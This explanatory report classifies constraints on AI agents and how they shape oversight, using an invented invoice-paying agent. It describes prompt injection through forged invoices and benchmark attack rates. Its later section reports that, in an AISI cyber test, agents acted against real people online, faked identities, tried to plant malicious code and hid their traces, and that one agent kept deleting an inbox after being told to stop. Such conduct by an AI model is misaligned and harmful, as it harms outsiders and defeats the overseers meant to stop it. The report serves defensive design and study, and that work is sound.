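# Kinds of constraints on AI agent behaviour and how they guide oversight

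## What it means to constrain an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose its next action. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and a wrong choice can delete a file or send money to a stranger. A constraint is a condition that an agent's actions, knowledge, information or timing must satisfy. Oversight means that a person or an automatic monitor checks the agent's work and can stop, correct or undo it. Constraints largely determine how much oversight an agent needs, because oversight has to catch whatever the constraints fail to prevent.

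### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt, a text containing the standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then either produces a final message for the user, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call, which is a single request to outside software, such as reading a file or running a command. When the model requests a tool call, the program makes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the final message.

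The model in this loop only produces text. Other software, usually called the harness, turns the model's requests into actions, such as changing a file or moving money between bank accounts. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats an agent as a model plus a harness, and points out that the model alone does not determine which actions it can take or what it sees. The loop also puts all the information available to the model, its context, into one growing text. That text contains both the company's instructions and whatever the tools have returned, including material that outsiders wrote.

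### One invoice, six calls

Take an invented example, an accounts agent that reads supplier invoices from email, checks them against purchase orders (the company's own records of what it ordered and at what price) and pays them. It handles 400 invoices a month. An invoice for £1,840 of packaging might go like this:

1. Open the new message in the invoices mailbox.
2. Extract the text of the attached PDF: supplier, amount, order number, bank account.
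3. Look up the supplier in the company's register.
4. Fetch the purchase order with that number.
5. Submit a payment of £1,840 to the payment system.
6. Record the payment in the ledger.

The purpose of the task is to compare the invoice with the order. The model does this in its own output, between the fourth and fifth tool calls, so the comparison isn't on the list of calls. Software that watches the tool calls can confirm that the agent fetched the order, but not that it compared the figures properly, unless the software repeats the comparison itself.

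Each numbered line is an action, a single tool call considered on its own. The whole job, from email to ledger, is a workflow, meaning a task carried out through many actions that build on one another. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) instead reserves "workflow" for a pipeline whose steps a developer has fixed in code, and contrasts it with an agent that picks its own steps. The recorded sequence of steps so far is the agent's path. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) stresses that the path is not settled in advance, and that the same agent can take different paths on the same task. If the packaging invoice lacks an order number, the agent may search the orders by supplier name, or write to the supplier and ask, and the job then takes nine calls instead of six.

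Actions and workflows need separate treatment because individually harmless actions can add up to a violation. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a database read followed by an email to an outside address. Our accounts agent has good reason to look up suppliers' prices and answer their emails, but it leaks information if it quotes one supplier's prices in a reply to another.

Email also exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which someone tries to redirect the agent by planting instructions in material it reads. The sender of a forged invoice might use white type on a white page to tell the agent that the finance director has already approved the sender's bank account.

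### Where a constraint can sit

Definitions of "constraint" vary in breadth. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) counts any signal from the surroundings that "guides, restricts, or evaluates" an AI system's behaviour, including unwritten professional custom as well as law. The narrower definition used here covers only conditions that a given run either met or didn't. "Never pay a new supplier without approval" qualifies, but nobody could say with confidence whether an agent had complied with "Be careful with new suppliers".

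A company can constrain an agent in four places. The first is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes how the company trains its Claude models by putting them in ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause and ask. The second is the text in the model's context, such as standing instructions or a policy document. The third is the harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls and can inspect and refuse each request. The fourth is the surrounding systems. A payment system has its own limits and a mailbox has its own permissions, and these apply to the agent as they would to a clerk, even when the harness has a bug.

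Liu's comparison of training with harness design explains why constraining an agent through only one of them is rarely enough. Training shapes what a model tends to do, while the harness sets the conditions under which the model may act, whatever its tendencies. A carefully trained model can still make a harmful call if the harness permits it, and a weak model can still produce bad work within a strict harness.

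Anthropic's breakdown of an agent (model, harness, tools, environment) is much like the list above, but it groups instructions and guardrails under "harness". I would separate the two for oversight, and the rule about new suppliers shows why.

### One rule in two forms

Suppose the company writes "never pay a new supplier without approval" into the agent's instructions. This is a stated constraint, which the agent receives in words and which works only if the agent follows it. The company could instead set its payment system to hold every payment to a supplier it has never paid before until a named manager releases it. This is an enforced constraint, because software outside the model imposes it regardless of what the model does.

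Instructing an agent not to make a payment and blocking the payment usually have the same result. They differ when the agent attempts the payment anyway. According to Kaptein and colleagues, an instruction makes bad paths less likely but provides no mechanism to stop an action once the agent has chosen it.

How often agents break stated rules depends heavily on the model and on the rule's wording. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that every model failed to comply under at least one realistic condition. Some models treated a rule as binding regardless of its wording. Others weighed it against deadlines, costs and what the user seemed to want, and naming a penalty could lead these models to treat a prohibited action as permitted if they accepted the penalty.

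Where a rule appears also affects how reliably an agent follows it. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gave 12 models the same rule in the same surroundings, changing only whether it appeared in the user's message or in a document the agent came across while working. In the baseline runs, gpt-oss-120b broke the rule in 12.9% of tasks when the user stated it and in 64.9% when a document did. Gemma 4 31B went from 1.5% to 66.0%. For six of the models the gap was only 0.5 to 5.2 percentage points, so choosing a better model helps considerably. But all 12 broke the rule more often when it came from a document, so a company that keeps its payment rules in a finance manual should probably not expect the manual to work as well as a direct instruction.

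An agent can also fail to follow a rule because it lacks the facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested prompts that contained an organisation's general rules but not the facts needed to apply them. The rules reduced violations inconsistently and did not eliminate them. The accounts agent would have the same problem with its rule about new suppliers if it couldn't see the payment history, because it would have no way to know which suppliers were new.

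*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 20 people who build software-engineering agents and a survey of 80, describes how a provider's update to a model can change an agent's planning and tool use even when the team has changed none of its own code, prompts or tools. An instruction that worked before an update may therefore need testing again afterwards, whereas the hold in the payment system doesn't depend on which model requests the payment.

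*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that something independent of the agent should enforce the rules by intercepting each tool call and checking it before it runs. This seems right for a rule about money, but such enforcement also has gaps.

An enforced constraint covers only the actions that pass through it. Codex runs its shell tool, which executes commands, inside a sandbox that restricts file and network access. Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from other providers, which have to supply their own guardrails. If the accounts agent could also log in to the bank's website, the hold in the payment system would not apply to payments made there.

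Software also has to test for something definite, so the block checks for "no earlier payment" in place of "new supplier". This check misses a common fraud in which someone posing as a long-standing supplier writes to say that its bank details have changed. The system finds earlier payments to that supplier and allows the new one. A model that reads the email might notice something suspicious, which is one reason to keep the instruction even after building the block.

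The agent also must not control the fact that the block depends on. If the manager's approval is a field in the supplier register, and the agent can edit the register, the agent can approve its own payment. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point to an old remedy from human organisations, which is that no single actor should both initiate and approve a consequential action.

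Developers often use both forms together. Codex enforces a sandbox and also gives the model a text description of it and instructions on when to ask the user for permission. The description presumably leads the model to try fewer actions that the sandbox would block, and the sandbox still works if the model ignores the description.

### Oversight before, during and after

Reid and colleagues define oversight as keeping agents' activity visible enough that the people responsible can interpret it and intervene. Someone who can read the accounts agent's log but can't halt a payment or reverse an entry therefore doesn't have oversight of it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate oversight from control, which they place before or during operation, and call the two together supervision. This report uses "oversight" in a broader sense that covers checks before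 an action, during a run and afterwards.

A check made before an action is a gate, which the action must pass before any software carries it out. A manager releasing a held payment is one example. Where to put gates depends partly on how many decisions they would require. The accounts agent makes six calls per invoice, or about 2,400 a month, so a gate on every call would require more than a hundred decisions each working day. A gate on payments alone would require 400 decisions a month, and a gate on first payments to new suppliers perhaps a dozen. Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval, which suggests that people would consider each decision more carefully if they had a dozen to make rather than 2,400.

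During a run, a person or monitor watches the agent's actions and can interrupt them, for instance when the agent starts to pay the same invoice twice. The interruption can be stated or enforced. Liu recounts an incident in which an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, kept deleting a security researcher's inbox despite explicit instructions to stop. A typed "stop" only adds text to the model's context, and the model may not act on it. Cutting off the agent's access to the mailbox works either way.

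After the agent has acted, somebody reads the recorded path, or reconciles the ledger with the bank statement, and repairs what went wrong. Kaptein and colleagues observe that such checks can detect a violation but can't prevent it. They are also the only checks available when a company rents an agent from a supplier that provides logs but no way to intercept the agent's actions. The value of an after-the-fact check depends on what the company can still undo. It can correct a wrong ledger entry at the end of the month with little harm done, but it may never recover a payment that the recipient has already withdrawn. That is a good reason to put the gate at the fifth call and leave the sixth to the monthly reconciliation.

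### Five kinds of constraint

Constraints also differ in what they limit. The table divides them into five kinds, and the sections on each kind follow the same order. This is a working division, not an established taxonomy. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) has a fairly similar published scheme, with limits on what an agent may perceive, do and change.

| Kind | What it controls | Example from the accounts agent |
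| --- | --- | --- |
| Execution constraint | Which actions the agent can carry out at all | The agent has no tool for editing suppliers' bank details |
| Behavioural constraint | How, or under what conditions, the agent uses the actions it has | The agent pays only when invoice and purchase order agree |
| Knowledge constraint | What the model has learned and holds in its weights | The company leaves bank details out of the data it trains the model on |
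| Information-access constraint | What data reaches the agent during a run, and where the agent may send it | The agent can open the invoices mailbox but not the payroll files |
| Time constraint | The order, duration, number of steps, expiry or planning horizon of the work | A manager's approval lapses after 24 hours |

Constraints of the same kind can be either stated or enforced. The rule about new suppliers is behavioural in both cases, and a 24-hour limit on approvals could be a sentence in the prompt or a timer in the payment system. Knowledge constraints don't fit neatly into either category. They are in the model's weights, so they don't depend on the agent following an instruction, but no software outside the model imposes them during a run. Someone has to test what the model knows to find out whether a knowledge constraint holds.

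## How constraints on agents have been classified

The division into five kinds sorts constraints by what they limit. Published schemes sort them by other properties, such as whether a constraint works on an AI's abilities or its motives, how strictly it binds, where software checks it, or what kind of mistake breaks it. Most of these schemes can be used together because they classify constraints by different properties. Each scheme's value for oversight depends on how much it helps someone checking the agent's work.

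### Abilities and motives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about AI far more capable than people, and was written long before AI agents handled tasks such as paying invoices. It divides methods of control into capability control, which restricts what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which influences what it wants to do (EA Forum, *motivation selection method*).

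*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of part of the book, lists the main forms of capability control:

- Boxing minimises the AI's contact with the outside world.
- Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperation is in its interest. One version discounts future rewards so heavily that long-term plans aren't worth the risk of detection.
- Stunting limits the AI's abilities or the information it gets.
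- Tripwires are tests that developers run without the AI's knowledge, shutting it down if it crosses some boundary.

*Superintelligence 14* summarises motivation selection, which includes writing rules or values directly into the AI and giving it goals that concern only a small part of the world. Bostrom expected developers to combine these methods with capability control, the other half of his classification.

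The split roughly resembles the one between enforced and stated constraints. However, incentives count as capability control, although they work by giving the AI a reason to behave. A tripwire limits nothing until the AI crosses it, so it is closer to oversight than to a constraint. The scheme is also too coarse for daily use, because somebody who learns that the accounts agent is "boxed" still doesn't know which of its six calls the box would stop.

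### SARC: where to check a constraint

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, sorts constraints by the response they require. (The name stands for state, action space, reward and constraints, the four things a designer has to specify.) A hard constraint permits no violations, a soft constraint permits them with a declared penalty, and an escalation constraint sets out when the agent must hand control to a person.

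The designer also fills in a kind of form for each constraint:

- its source, such as a law, a contract or an operational need
- its class: hard, soft or escalation
- its predicate, the exact test that software applies to the situation and the proposed action
- its verification point: before, during or after the action
- its response: block, log, escalate or abort
- its operating point, meaning how the designer has calibrated the check

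Besanson says a constraint with any field missing "is a comment". A developer could write the predicate in an existing rule language such as AgentSpec, but would still have to decide which test to write and where to run it.

SARC then assigns the constraints to four sites in the agent loop. A gate checks each proposed call before it runs. An action-time monitor watches the call in progress and can interrupt it. A post-action auditor examines the result, so it can only prevent later actions. An escalation router sends flagged cases to a person and refuses the action if no answer comes in time. Hard constraints go to the gate whenever the proposed call contains enough information to tell whether it violates them. Soft constraints go to the monitor or the auditor, which have access to what happened.

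Besanson tested this in a simulation of purchasing. Each of 50 runs contained 1,000 orders with a median value of about €4,900, and an average of 13.5% of orders involved a first-time supplier. Orders above €50,000 needed approval (a hard constraint), first-time suppliers needed review (an escalation constraint), and purchasing was supposed to slow down once spending over 24 hours reached €475,000 (a soft constraint). The simulated agent was rewarded for the total amount it spent, so it gained by breaking these rules. The table gives averages per run.

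| Method of control | Large orders placed without approval | New suppliers cleared without review | Breaches of the 24-hour spending limit | Cases sent to a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit afterwards only | 26.8 | 132.3 | 949.8 | 0 |
| Filter on the agent's text | 19.4 | 132.7 | 947.4 | 0 |
| Fixed workflow rules | 0 | 129.0 | 935.6 | 0 |
| General policy engine | 0 | 0 | 937.1 | 133.8 |
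| SARC | 0 | 0 | 98.8 | 160.2 |

Most of these results follow from how Besanson set up the simulation. The text filter does slightly better than an audit because Besanson assumed it would catch a quarter of the large orders. The policy engine fails on the spending limit because it had no instruction to slow purchasing, and Besanson expects it would do about as well as SARC if it had one. So the table illustrates what happens when nobody assigns a response to a rule, but it is little evidence of how often real agents would break these rules.

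A second experiment made the enforcement unreliable. When the check missed 10% of violations and the enforcement software failed 5% of the time, 3.66 large orders per run went through without approval. Besanson concludes that the remaining violations depend on enforcement errors and not on how many opportunities the agent has to break the rule. The claim about opportunities doesn't follow from this result. At those two error rates, 14.5% of violations get through, and 14.5% of 26.8 is 3.9, which matches the observed 3.66 within the simulation's margin of error. Twice as many large orders would presumably produce twice as many unapproved ones. If the accounts agent's workload doubled, the company would have to halve the gate's error rate to keep the number of bad payments the same.

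### Lists of permissions and lists of failures

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) represents an agent's authority as a vector of eleven parts: the actions it may take, the resources it may use, the scope of its actions, value limits, its level of autonomy, its right to delegate, the approvals it needs, the environments it may run in, operating constraints, obligations and a period of validity. The company sets the maximum authority, but the authority in force at a given moment can be lower. For example, a trading agent that has been tested only in calm markets might lose the right to trade by itself in a turbulent market but keep the right to recommend trades, even though the agent has not changed.

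Shajari also separates authority from capability and role. An agent with the role of research analyst may still be able to write a valid order to a broker, but that ability doesn't give it permission to send one.

An agent with permission to act may still not be authorised to make a particular request. In one of Shajari's examples, a trading agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and an order for $8,000 has received the compliance clearance it needs. If somebody then withdraws the clearance, the system should refuse the order, even though the agent's limit is still $10,000. An overseer who looks only at the agent's permissions would wrongly think the order was authorised. Shajari's prototype, which ran against a simulated broker, does not yet implement this check.

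A permission list starts from what the company wants to allow. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, started from runs that had gone wrong without any attacker being involved, and sorted the failures by the constraint that the agent had broken:

- Goal: did the user authorise this action?
- Capability: can the system actually support it?
- Factual: does the agent have evidence for what it claims about the outside world?
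- Procedural: did the agent complete the required checks first?
- State: does the agent correctly track what has already happened?

If someone asks the accounts agent only to check an invoice and it pays the invoice, it breaks the goal constraint. It breaks a procedural constraint if it pays without comparing the invoice with the order, and a state constraint if it tells the finance team that a payment went through after the payment system returned an error. The labels depend on the direct cause rather than the damage, which is useful because the same £1,840 loss could need a different fix in each case.

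HINTBench contains 596 runs averaging 24 steps. The researchers asked models to judge completed runs and scored the models' answers on a 100-point scale that penalises both misses and false alarms. On the synthetic runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 at telling risky runs from safe ones, but 46 when it had to locate the risky steps to within three steps and name the broken constraint. Human evaluators scored 91 and 82 on these tasks. In a separate test, the researchers cut unsafe runs off just after the first risky action, and the best model scored only 64 at telling them from safe ones. These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may well do better. But a monitor that performs like these models could often flag a risky run correctly and still direct the person responding to the wrong step.

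### How strictly a rule binds, and how freely an agent acts

*Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* sorts constraints partly by when they arise and how strictly they bind. A predefined constraint exists before the task begins, and a dynamic one arises or changes during the task. A hard constraint is mandatory, but a soft one allows exceptions or can be weighed against other aims. For example, a statutory privacy rule would be predefined and hard, while a preference that a user mentions halfway through a conversation would be dynamic and soft.

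"Timing" here means when the rule is introduced, not the timing of the agent's work. If the finance director freezes payments to one supplier mid-month, the freeze is a dynamic constraint, but it is a time constraint only if it has an end date.

Whether a rule is "hard" is also separate from whether it is "enforced", though the two are easily confused. A company can consider a rule mandatory but only write it in a prompt, in which case the rule is hard but only stated. Besanson calls a regulatory rule in this position "an aspiration". Software can also enforce a soft rule, as when SARC slows purchasing down. An overseer needs to know both how serious a violation would be and whether anything stops it.

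In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) classify agents on two five-level scales. Autonomy ranges from a person commanding each step to a person only monitoring. Agency covers what the agent can perceive and affect. It ranges from reasoning over supplied text to making changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. A more autonomous agent gives people fewer chances to correct its mistakes, so Safin and Balta recommend narrowing an agent's agency as its autonomy increases. They offer this as a qualitative sketch and haven't measured the trade-off.

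Their most useful point for oversight is that reversibility is a property of the action, while the need for approval is part of the agent's autonomy setting. For example, a manager's approval doesn't make a payment easier to recover. The two scales, agency and autonomy, can still be hard to separate. When the payment system holds a new supplier's payment for a manager's approval, the agent loses some autonomy because it must wait, and some agency because it now creates a pending record that the manager can cancel.

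### The schemes against the five kinds

The table places each scheme's categories under the kinds of constraint they most closely match. A dash means the scheme has no category for that kind.

| Scheme | Execution | Behavioural | Knowledge | Information access | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom | Boxing | Directly specified rules, narrow goals | Stunting of abilities | Boxing, stunting of information | Heavy discounting of future rewards |
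| Besanson | Action space: the registered tools | Most hard, soft and escalation constraints | – | State: what the agent can retrieve and remember | Maximum number of actions, deadline for a person's answer |
| Shajari | Permitted actions, value limits, environments | Approvals, obligations | Optional limits on learning | Resources, where these are data | Period of validity |
| Wang and colleagues | Capability | Goal, factual, state, most procedural | – | – | Procedural, where order matters |
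| *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* | Technical limits | Institutional and professional rules | – | Legal limits on data access | Workflow rules about order |
| Safin and Balta | Agency: tools | Autonomy: when a person takes part | – | Agency: data | Pauses at fixed steps |

The knowledge column is nearly empty. The recent schemes are mostly meant for organisations that deploy a model but often have no say in its training. That is a reason to leave knowledge constraints out of a deployment checklist, but an overseer still has to ask what the model knows.

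### Hard cases

Suppose the payment system refuses any single payment above £5,000. This is an execution constraint, because certain calls can't go through. A cap of £50,000 a day is both an execution constraint and a time constraint, because a £3,000 payment that fails this afternoon may succeed tomorrow. Any limit that waiting would lift includes a time constraint. Checking the daily cap requires a running total as well as the proposed payment. The company may well need both caps, because an agent subject only to the £5,000 limit can pay a £12,000 invoice in three parts.

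Besanson places the check on the rolling spending limit after the action, when the auditor can see completed spending, which suits a soft limit. If the £50,000 limit were mandatory, a gate could add each proposed payment to the running total and block any payment that would take the total over the limit.

The company doesn't give the accounts agent the password to the bank's website, so that it can't make payments there. This sounds like an execution constraint, but it works by withholding information. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) separates a permission policy, which governs the tools and resources each agent may use, from an information-flow policy, which governs what agents may share with one another. The distinction helps because the two fail differently. Withholding the password stops working if the agent finds it in an old email in the invoices mailbox or gets it from another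 agent, whereas a block by the bank on payments from the agent's account works even if the agent knows the password.

Withholding the password is best classed as an information-access constraint whose goal is to limit execution. Checking it means looking for the password in everything the agent can read, including messages from other agents, while checking the bank's refusal requires only the bank's settings and perhaps a test payment.

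Suppose the model's training data contained nothing about the file format that the bank uses for bulk payments. The model can't produce such a file from memory, but if the agent can search the web, it can find the bank's manual and bring the instructions into its context. The knowledge constraint still holds in the sense that the weights haven't changed, but the agent can now produce the file, which the company hoped to prevent.

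The company would also have to restrict the agent's searches to keep it from acquiring the skill, and even that may not be enough for a capable model. *Superintelligence 13* cautions that a strong AI may infer a lot from little information. Testing the model without its tools would miss this problem, so the company has to test the agent with the same search access and files it will have in use.

### What an overseer needs to know

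An overseer needs to know three things about each constraint, all of them harder to find out than they sound: what it limits, where it is enforced, and what someone must see to check it.

The limits on an agent's actions can be hard to judge from its code. For *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) had three researchers rate the autonomy of ten applications by reading their code without running them. The applications were built with AutoGen, a framework for making agents. The raters' agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.67 on how the agents' interactions were organised but only 0.30 on which actions the system could take. One difficulty was that developers can add their own tools or bring in other frameworks. A list of approved tools may therefore be a poor guide to what an agent can do, particularly if one of the tools runs arbitrary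 code.

Besanson distinguishes four places where a rule can be enforced, from least to most robust: the prompt, the code that runs the agent, the tools themselves, and systems outside the agent's process. Writing the place of enforcement beside each rule would show which mandatory rules exist only in a prompt.

Some rules, however, have to stay in the prompt. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) recommends enforcing a rule during the run only if four conditions hold: software can observe the event before it happens, the rule is definite enough to decide, the business can tolerate the interruption, and a later review would come too late. The hold on new suppliers' payments meets all four. A rule that the agent should write politely to suppliers fails at least the second, and a weekly review of its sent messages would probably be enough.

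The information needed to check a rule is the easiest part to overlook. *ActPlane* (2026), which proposes enforcing agents' rules in the operating system, points out that many rules concern the order of events or the movement of data, which checks on tool calls can't detect. The rule that an invoice and purchase order must agree presents a similar problem, because a request to pay £1,840 to a given account contains neither document. To enforce the rule in the payment system, the company would have to send both documents with the request.

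## Execution constraints: which actions the agent can carry out

Execution constraints limit which actions an agent can carry out. For example, the accounts agent might have no tool for editing suppliers' bank details, or be limited to payments of up to £5,000. These limits are easier to check than whether an invoice matches its purchase order, because the first depends only on how the company set up the agent and the second only requires looking at the amount in the payment request. Companies usually aim for least privilege, which means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires.

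### From a missing tool to a sandbox

The coarsest method is to leave a tool out. The developer decides this before the run, and the harness needs no further check. If the model requests a tool that doesn't exist, the harness can only return an error. Without a payment tool, the accounts agent can't pay the wrong person, but it also can't make the payments its job requires.

An allowlist leaves the tools installed but specifies which ones the agent may use, perhaps for one task only. Before running a call, the harness checks the tool's name against the list and refuses the call if the name isn't there. The model then normally gets an error message instead of a result, and the loop continues. A blocklist specifies forbidden tools instead, so it lets through any tool its author didn't think to list.

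Limits on arguments apply at the same moment but also cover the values in the call, such as the amount and the receiving account, so the harness can refuse one payment and allow another made with the same tool.

A scoped credential moves the check to another system. A credential is the password or digital key that the agent's software presents when it connects to a system such as a mail server. A scoped credential permits only certain actions, such as reading the invoices mailbox but not deleting from it. The mail server checks the credential when a request arrives and returns an error if the request is forbidden, so the limit holds even if the agent reaches the server by an unplanned route. Credentials can expire, which makes them a time constraint as well.

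A sandbox is a closed-off environment where the agent's commands run. The operating system checks each attempt by a program to open a file or connect to a network address, no matter which command started the program. A forbidden attempt fails, and the model usually receives the error. This is the most fine-grained of the five methods because it covers the individual operations inside a tool call. But the operating system has no information about invoices, so although it can confine the agent to one folder and one server, it can't distinguish a correct payment sent to that server from a wrong one.

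Sandboxes also save people work, because the harness can run a confined command without asking anyone. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, by 84% in the company's own use. That figure doesn't measure safety, which depends on whether the sandbox stopped the commands that a careful person would have refused.

### A payment rule at work

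Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system for writing and enforcing limits on tools and their arguments. In a simplified version of its notation, a rule for the accounts agent might look like this:

```
allow submit_payment
  when amount <= 5000
  and account in [accounts in the supplier register]
otherwise return "Payment not allowed: check amount and account"
```

Suppose this is the only rule about payments. The agent has matched the £1,840 packaging invoice with its order and requests a payment to the supplier's account. Before the request reaches the payment system, Progent checks its values against the conditions in the rules for this tool, applying rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one. The amount is below 5,000 and the account is on the list, so Progent passes the request on unchanged.

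The agent next receives a forged invoice for the same amount, with a prompt injection in hidden text. Suppose the injection works, and the agent requests a payment of £1,840 to the forger's account. The amount is allowed, but the account isn't on the list. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so the payment system never receives the request. The hidden text can't influence this check, because it uses only the tool's name and arguments and involves no language model.

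After Progent blocks an action, it can stop the agent, notify the user or return a message to the model. By default it returns a message with the reason and a request to "try other tools or arguments". That is sensible if the agent has looked in the wrong folder, but it seems like bad advice for payments. If an agent is told that an invoice is over the limit and that it should try other arguments, it might well pay the invoice in parts. I expect most finance departments would prefer the software to notify a person.

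The rule will also block some harmless payments. If a supplier really has changed banks, its invoices will fail the check until somebody other than the agent updates the register.

### How well Progent works

Writing new rules by hand for every task would take too long, so Progent uses a language model to write them. The model drafts the initial rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true at once, then compares the old and new rules.

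A change to the rules on an agent's tool calls is a narrowing if the new rules allow no call that the old ones didn't. Narrowings take effect automatically. Any other change is an expansion, which needs approval from a person or from a standing instruction. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls therefore cannot grow, even if planted text has fooled the model that writes the rules.

This guarantee depends on how narrow the starting rules are. They might allow payments to any account because nobody knows yet which supplier the invoice is from. A forged invoice could then lead the rule-writing model to allow payments only to the forger's account, and because this narrows the rules, it would take effect without approval. The company can prevent this with fixed rules, which Progent applies before the task's rules. It must write them as prohibitions, such as "forbid payments to accounts outside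 the register", because a call that the fixed rules neither allow nor forbid goes on to the task's rules, which may allow it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks that include prompt injections. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which also wrote the rules. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Setting | Successful attacks |
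| --- | --- |
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Starting rules only, with no changes during the run | 2.5% |
| Changes allowed, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Changes allowed, every expansion refused automatically | Below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the starting rules and every expansion | 0% |

The headline result of 1.0% comes from automatic approval, a setting in which the solver's check doesn't block anything. Most of the improvement came from the starting rules, which were a language model's guess at what the task would need, enforced by ordinary software. The agent still completed its legitimate tasks at about the same rate. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so a person reviewing expansions would have had few to read.

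A rival defence removed whole tools that a task didn't seem to need. It stopped fewer attacks than Progent and interfered more with legitimate work, because it could only allow every use of a tool or none. This is decent evidence that limiting a tool's arguments is worth the effort.

On ASB, another prompt-injection benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate ones. Rules the researchers wrote by hand stopped all the attacks. The absolute reduction is smaller for models that better resist planted instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4 running the agent on AgentDojo, the rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

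*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that planted text could get Progent's rules relaxed during an update. That is true when updates are approved automatically, but if a person must approve any expansion of the agent's permissions, the attack works only if that person also approves the change. The paper's other objection is harder to answer, because the guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and people make mistakes when they write rules by hand.

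### Tools that contain other tools

An allowlist does little to limit an agent if one of the allowed tools can do what the excluded tools do. Examples include a shell, which can run any command, and a code interpreter.

Suppose the company gives the accounts agent a Python interpreter to help it read badly scanned PDFs. The interpreter also lets the agent do nearly everything the computer can do. The rule above still applies to the payment tool, but a short program could bypass it by contacting the payment system directly, if the machine has a connection to that system and a valid key. A program could also delete the ledger or email the supplier register to a stranger.

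Limits on arguments don't help much here, because the argument is a program. A developer can block commands containing certain words, but there are many ways to write the same operation, and a command that runs a saved script doesn't show what the script does. Sandboxes and scoped credentials still work, because they restrict what the program can do when it runs. The company could run the interpreter in a sandbox that has no network access and no keys, and exchange only PDFs and text with it. A tool that can only extract text from PDFs would be simpler, if it can handle the scans.

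Which tool calls Progent checks also depends on where it is installed. If a company installs it as a relay between the agent and its outside tools, calls to tools built into the agent bypass it. Installing Progent inside the agent's own code covers those calls too, but requires changing that code.

### Permissions wider than the task

Shi and colleagues point out that rules loose enough for every task don't stop attacks, and that rules made for one task are too restrictive for any other. The accounts agent may need to email a supplier about one in twenty of its 400 invoices, but it can send email while handling all of them unless somebody adjusts its permissions each time. People also widen permissions for convenience, such as by approving a whole class of commands to stop the approval prompts.

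Some resources are hard to limit to one use. A developer who turns on internet access so that an agent can download software also lets it send messages, open accounts and upload files. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this in a test in July 2026.

### The July 2026 test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of how well AI models can attack computer networks. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, in a simulated network called a cyber range. AISI compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. The agents worked in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI gave the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it. It also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block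 dangerous cyber activity.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. Mythos 5 had 43 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of them.

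In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted the code as a proposed change and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer caught the malicious code and rejected it. In another case, an agent left public messages explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

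AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. It had no monitor specifically for the evaluation. Its general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

Neither an enforced nor a stated constraint covered the most serious actions in this test. AISI had given the agents the internet connection, so they didn't need to break out of the sandbox, and none did, although models have got around isolation in other cases. AISI also had not told the agents not to use the connection against real people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

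The difficulty of the task probably contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope. In seven of ten such runs, Mythos 5 tried to attack the route that its instructions prohibited, according to AISI figures summarised in XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake doesn't fully explain it.

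### Replays with a real target

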